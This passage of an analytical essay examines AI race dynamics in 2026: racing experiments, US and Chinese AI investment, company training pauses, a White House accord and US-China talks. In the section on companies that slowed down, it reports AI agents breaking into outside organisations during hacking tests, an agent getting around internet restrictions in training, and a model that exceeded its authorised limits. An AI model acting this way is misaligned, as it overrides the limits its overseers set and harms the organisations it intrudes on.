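The human players had an average age of 28.5, decided alone and competed for a £2 prize in a session of about 20 minutes. Governments and companies decide through institutions, over years, and can negotiate with their rivals, which these players could not do. The exact shares of unsafe play are therefore unlikely to apply to them. The tendency to match a rival's last move is more likely to apply, because people also do this in many repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments.

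A larger gap is that the setback hit only the player who had taken the risk. The similar results at 60 and 90 percent don't support Tan's claim that the size of a shared catastrophe deters nobody, because players could avoid the setback by playing safe or by losing, and because the groups differed in how likely the setback was, not in how severe it was.

Researchers could test the shared case with a modified version of the game. Each player would start with either nothing or 100 units, and a setback would take those units as well as the player's earnings. In the private version, only the player who caused the setback would lose them. In the shared version, a single draw based on the winner's unsafe choices would decide whether both players lost everything. The table gives the average payoffs against a rival who always plays unsafe, with a maximum risk of 60 percent.

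| Version | Starting units | Always safe | Always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private setback | 0 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| Private setback | 100 | 105.4 | 67.2 |
| Shared setback | 0 | 2.2 | 27.2 |
| Shared setback | 100 | 42.2 | 67.2 |

Having more to lose makes safe play the better choice in the private version, but in the shared version the starting units cancel out, as the ruin cost does in Tan's model, and unsafe play is better by 25 units whatever the starting sum. If people also became more careful in the shared version when they had more to lose, they would be departing from Tan's logic or expecting their rival to play safe, since a larger starting sum favours safe play against a safe rival in both versions. To distinguish between these explanations, the experimenters would need to ask players what they expected their rival to do, and pay them for accurate answers.

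Another group could play a shared version in which each unsafe player adds a separate 60 percent risk. With 100 starting units, playing unsafe against an unsafe rival would be worth 26.9, less than the 42.2 from playing safe. This would test whether people hold back when a second racer adds to the danger, as the moratorium model by Roussel and his co-authors predicts for a large enough catastrophe. Bystanders who made no choices but lost money in a setback could represent the rest of the world.

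## What governments and companies have done

Governments and AI companies compete for far more than the £2 at stake in the race experiments, and their conduct in 2026 is a rough test of the models' assumptions about them.

### One race or several?

In most of the models, both players pursue the same prize. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve manufacturing, health care, research and public services, and are not trying to reach AGI. Chan added that they see robots and other physical uses of AI as a national strength.

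Companies in the two countries also invest very different amounts. In April, Chan put the 2026 investment plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion. After their first-quarter results, the Financial Times put the total at about $725 billion, 77 percent more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest just over $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year, compared with the roughly $80 billion Microsoft spent in 2025.

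| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Private companies and capital markets | Companies, with heavy state and local support |
| What they build | Very large data centres for the most advanced models | Cheaper models, robots and a domestic chip industry |
| How companies offer their best models | Mostly closed, for a fee | Often free to download and adapt |
| Official emphasis | Leading in the most advanced AI | Spreading AI through the economy |

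China's choices may reflect necessity more than preference. Chan says Chinese labs work on efficiency largely because export controls and scarce capital limit their computing power, and DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about reaching AGI. It is hard to tell from China's behavior alone whether it lacks the means to race or doesn't want to.

There is also some evidence that China is not set on reaching AGI first. The United States licenses sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had ordered few while China built its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A country set on reaching AGI first would presumably buy all the computing power it could get. However, the American tariff and quantity limit also discourage orders, and Bessent gave no figures.

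China is racing to become self-sufficient in chips. Chan compares its programme to the Manhattan Project and says domestic chips took nearly 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025. Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90 percent of that market.

Whether China leads in adoption is less clear. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, compares three surveys. In one from 2024, 83 percent of Chinese organisations used generative AI, against 65 percent of American ones. McKinsey found almost no difference in 2025 (56 percent in Greater China and 57 percent in North America). Microsoft estimated that 15.4 percent of working-age people in China used AI, against 26.3 percent in the United States. China has a much clearer lead in industrial robots, with more than five times as many in its factories as the United States had in 2024.

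If China cares less than the United States about reaching AGI first, the first-mover advantage in the RAND model is smaller for China, and mutual restraint is easier for it to accept. The American case for racing also weakens, because it depends on China already racing or being likely to. But China's military wants AI for attack and defence, so different economic aims don't end the security rivalry.

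The American and Chinese economies also benefit from each other. Airbnb's customer service relies on Alibaba's Qwen model, and CSIS counts 286 Chinese companies on American stock exchanges. In the security formula of Catalini et al., a rival's capability always lowers a country's payoff, but an American company that builds on a free Chinese model gains from China's capability.

Most countries are on neither the American nor the Chinese side. The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), an essay from the University of Cambridge, argues that the arms-race picture treats a fight for market share between American and Chinese companies as a contest between their governments, and makes AI policy elsewhere look like a choice of sides. The essay recommends that other countries identify the foreign parts, data and models they depend on, support open models, and use public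 purchasing to build up local firms. Vietnam, for example, combines a domestic champion with foreign partnerships.

This is sound advice about trade and growth, but it does not address the risk of a shared catastrophe, because the essay dismisses superintelligence next year as fanciful. If the danger is real, countries outside the race face it with no say in how fast the race goes.

### Does fear of the rival drive the spending?

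American officials certainly invoke China. Bessent called the lead of American labs the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. In October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and keep America in the lead, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.)

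Chip controls are better evidence of Washington's motives than speeches, because they reduce American companies' sales. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips through data centres abroad. A government that cared only about income would have little reason to do this, so the controls support the assumption that Washington objects to its rival's capability in itself, apart from any effect on American income.

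Companies' heavy spending on AI is better explained by commercial reasons than by geopolitical rivalry. CSIS says American investors expect large productivity gains soon, and that capital markets have given companies such as OpenAI high valuations despite limited revenue. OpenAI's annualised revenue has since passed $40 billion, The Business Times reported in August 2026. Amodei said in May that Anthropic had planned its capacity for tenfold yearly growth, but that revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter, according to the French site Clubic. A company growing that fast would buy more computing power even if China had no AI industry.

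The U.S. government also has a domestic motive for supporting the AI boom. CSIS reports that without information-processing equipment and software, American GDP would have grown by only 0.1 percent in the first half of 2025.

Rising spending alone doesn't show which of these motives is behind it. Suppose a company would earn 30 by building a data centre now. If waiting a year would earn it 20, it builds now regardless of what rivals do. If waiting would earn it 40 when no rival builds first and 10 when one does, it builds now only if it thinks a rival has more than a one-in-three chance of building first. The company spends the same money on the same date in both cases, but it is preempting a rival only in the second.

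The rival an American company fears may be another American company. Google, Microsoft and Amazon together have more than half of the world market for cloud infrastructure, so each has more customers to lose to the other two than to Alibaba. Rising spending in both countries therefore doesn't show that the United States and China are reacting to each other, as Tan's account of acceleration requires.

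### Companies that slowed down

Two companies slowed down, at least briefly, in the summer of 2026, although in several of the economic models no company does so while its rivals continue. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release. The company also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during tests, stopped external hacking evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

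OpenAI paused the training of its latest models again in late September. The Press Trust of India attributed the decision to an agent that got around internet restrictions during training, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

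These acts are hard to reconcile with any economic model in which a developer goes at full speed whatever happens. They fit *Cooperating against Catastrophe* better, since its firms can slow down, wait for safety to improve and speed up again. But they are weak evidence that a company would make a large sacrifice to reduce a shared risk. An agent that breaks into other organisations exposes its own developer to lawsuits, lost customers and regulation. An AI model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, so shelving it need not involve a trade-off between safety and profit.

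Short pauses also reduce a lab's expected payoff only slightly. In Gan's calibration, a lab that delays alone loses about 2.75 percent of that payoff per month, or roughly 1.4 percent for two weeks. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its policy on longer pauses by dropping a pledge to stop development when safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors.

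When OpenAI paused in September, its rivals did not visibly follow. Google announced its Gemini 4 Argon model on 30 September, although it must have prepared the announcement well before OpenAI stopped. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms follow a rival that stops because they know it has stopped for good, whereas OpenAI had promised to resume.

On 12 September, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate on its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to letting in the evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model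 over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported.

The disagreement continued within Meta's leadership. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that on 22 November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people could lose control of superintelligence and called on researchers to leave the "default path".

A company gives up nothing by supporting a joint slowdown until the others agree to one, so its support reveals no more about payoffs than the exchange at Davos did. Admitting evaluators goes beyond a statement of support, but it doesn't limit how fast a company develops AI. It would help companies pace themselves mainly if rivals could learn what the evaluators saw.

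### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each signatory agreed to:

- monitor its models' abilities and alignment, including the risk that they hack into other systems;
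- have an internal team check that this monitoring works;
- hire an outside auditor or evaluator;
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of the results.

The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement names no common auditor or testing method. None of the four commitments limits how fast a company may develop AI, and Gan's analysis suggests that audits of this kind would not stop the race. The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, so the accord gives rivals no new way to see whether a competitor is holding back. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and the text allows these to be made law later.

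Companies and officials met on 3 December to set deadlines, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies are to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then. The White House announced no penalty for missing any of these dates.

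Trump has ruled out much more than this for now. At the Asia-Pacific summit in November, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI.

### Talks between the United States and China

In September, the US and China held their first dialogue on AI within their trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly the same except that one calls the technology AI and the other calls it super intelligence.

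A US-China channel for AI incidents could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's runaway AI agent broke into a Chinese power grid, Washington would need a way to persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack. But The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asked what counts as an incident and who in each country would answer. Bessent expected the next talks to cover how to test advanced models before release.

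Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The governments scheduled another AI dialogue for 27 November, the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported.

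The United States and China coordinate only where neither has to give up any capability. Washington tightened its chip rules in the same week as the summit, and China threatened countermeasures. This fits a model in which each side fears some shared accidents but still wants to stay ahead. The talks may help each government learn how seriously the other takes the danger, which is necessary for restraint according to the RAND report, but they don't yet give either side a way to check.

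In the same AFP report, published by The Straits Times, Chan said that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk. If so, a smaller lead could end the talks. Chan's view fits the finding by Emery-Xu and colleagues that states compete less when they know one is far ahead. Chan considers an arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

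Researchers would learn more about why companies invest in AI from how their plans change after unexpected news about a rival than from spending totals. If a rival announces a long delay, a company that was hurrying because it feared that rival should slow down, while one that is building to meet customer demand should continue, or even speed up to win the rival's customers. OpenAI's September pause could test this if researchers could see other companies' chip orders and release plans from just before and just after it, and knew how long those companies expected it to last.

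The same method could distinguish fear of China from fear of domestic competitors. If American companies revise their plans more after a new model from Google than after an equally good one from DeepSeek, domestic competition is the stronger motive.

Sales contracts would help test whether customer demand explains why companies are building computing capacity. If a company has already sold most of the capacity it is building, demand is enough to explain the construction, without any fear of a rival. By Gan's figure, at least 73 percent of one lab's computing costs go to uses other than serving paying customers, which leaves plenty of room for other motives. However, companies in any industry pay for research before they earn anything from it.

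How Chinese labs respond to changes in their access to chips is useful evidence. If easier access led them to train much larger models, a shortage of chips had been holding them back. If they used the extra chips mainly to serve more customers, that would support Chan's account of Chinese priorities.

It is hard to tell whether companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game, since their public statements fit both. A short, one-off joint pause in training, with no penalties, would help distinguish them. A company that trusted the others to pause would also pause in a coordination game, but would secretly keep training in a prisoner's dilemma. Investigators could later check each company's training records against its promise.
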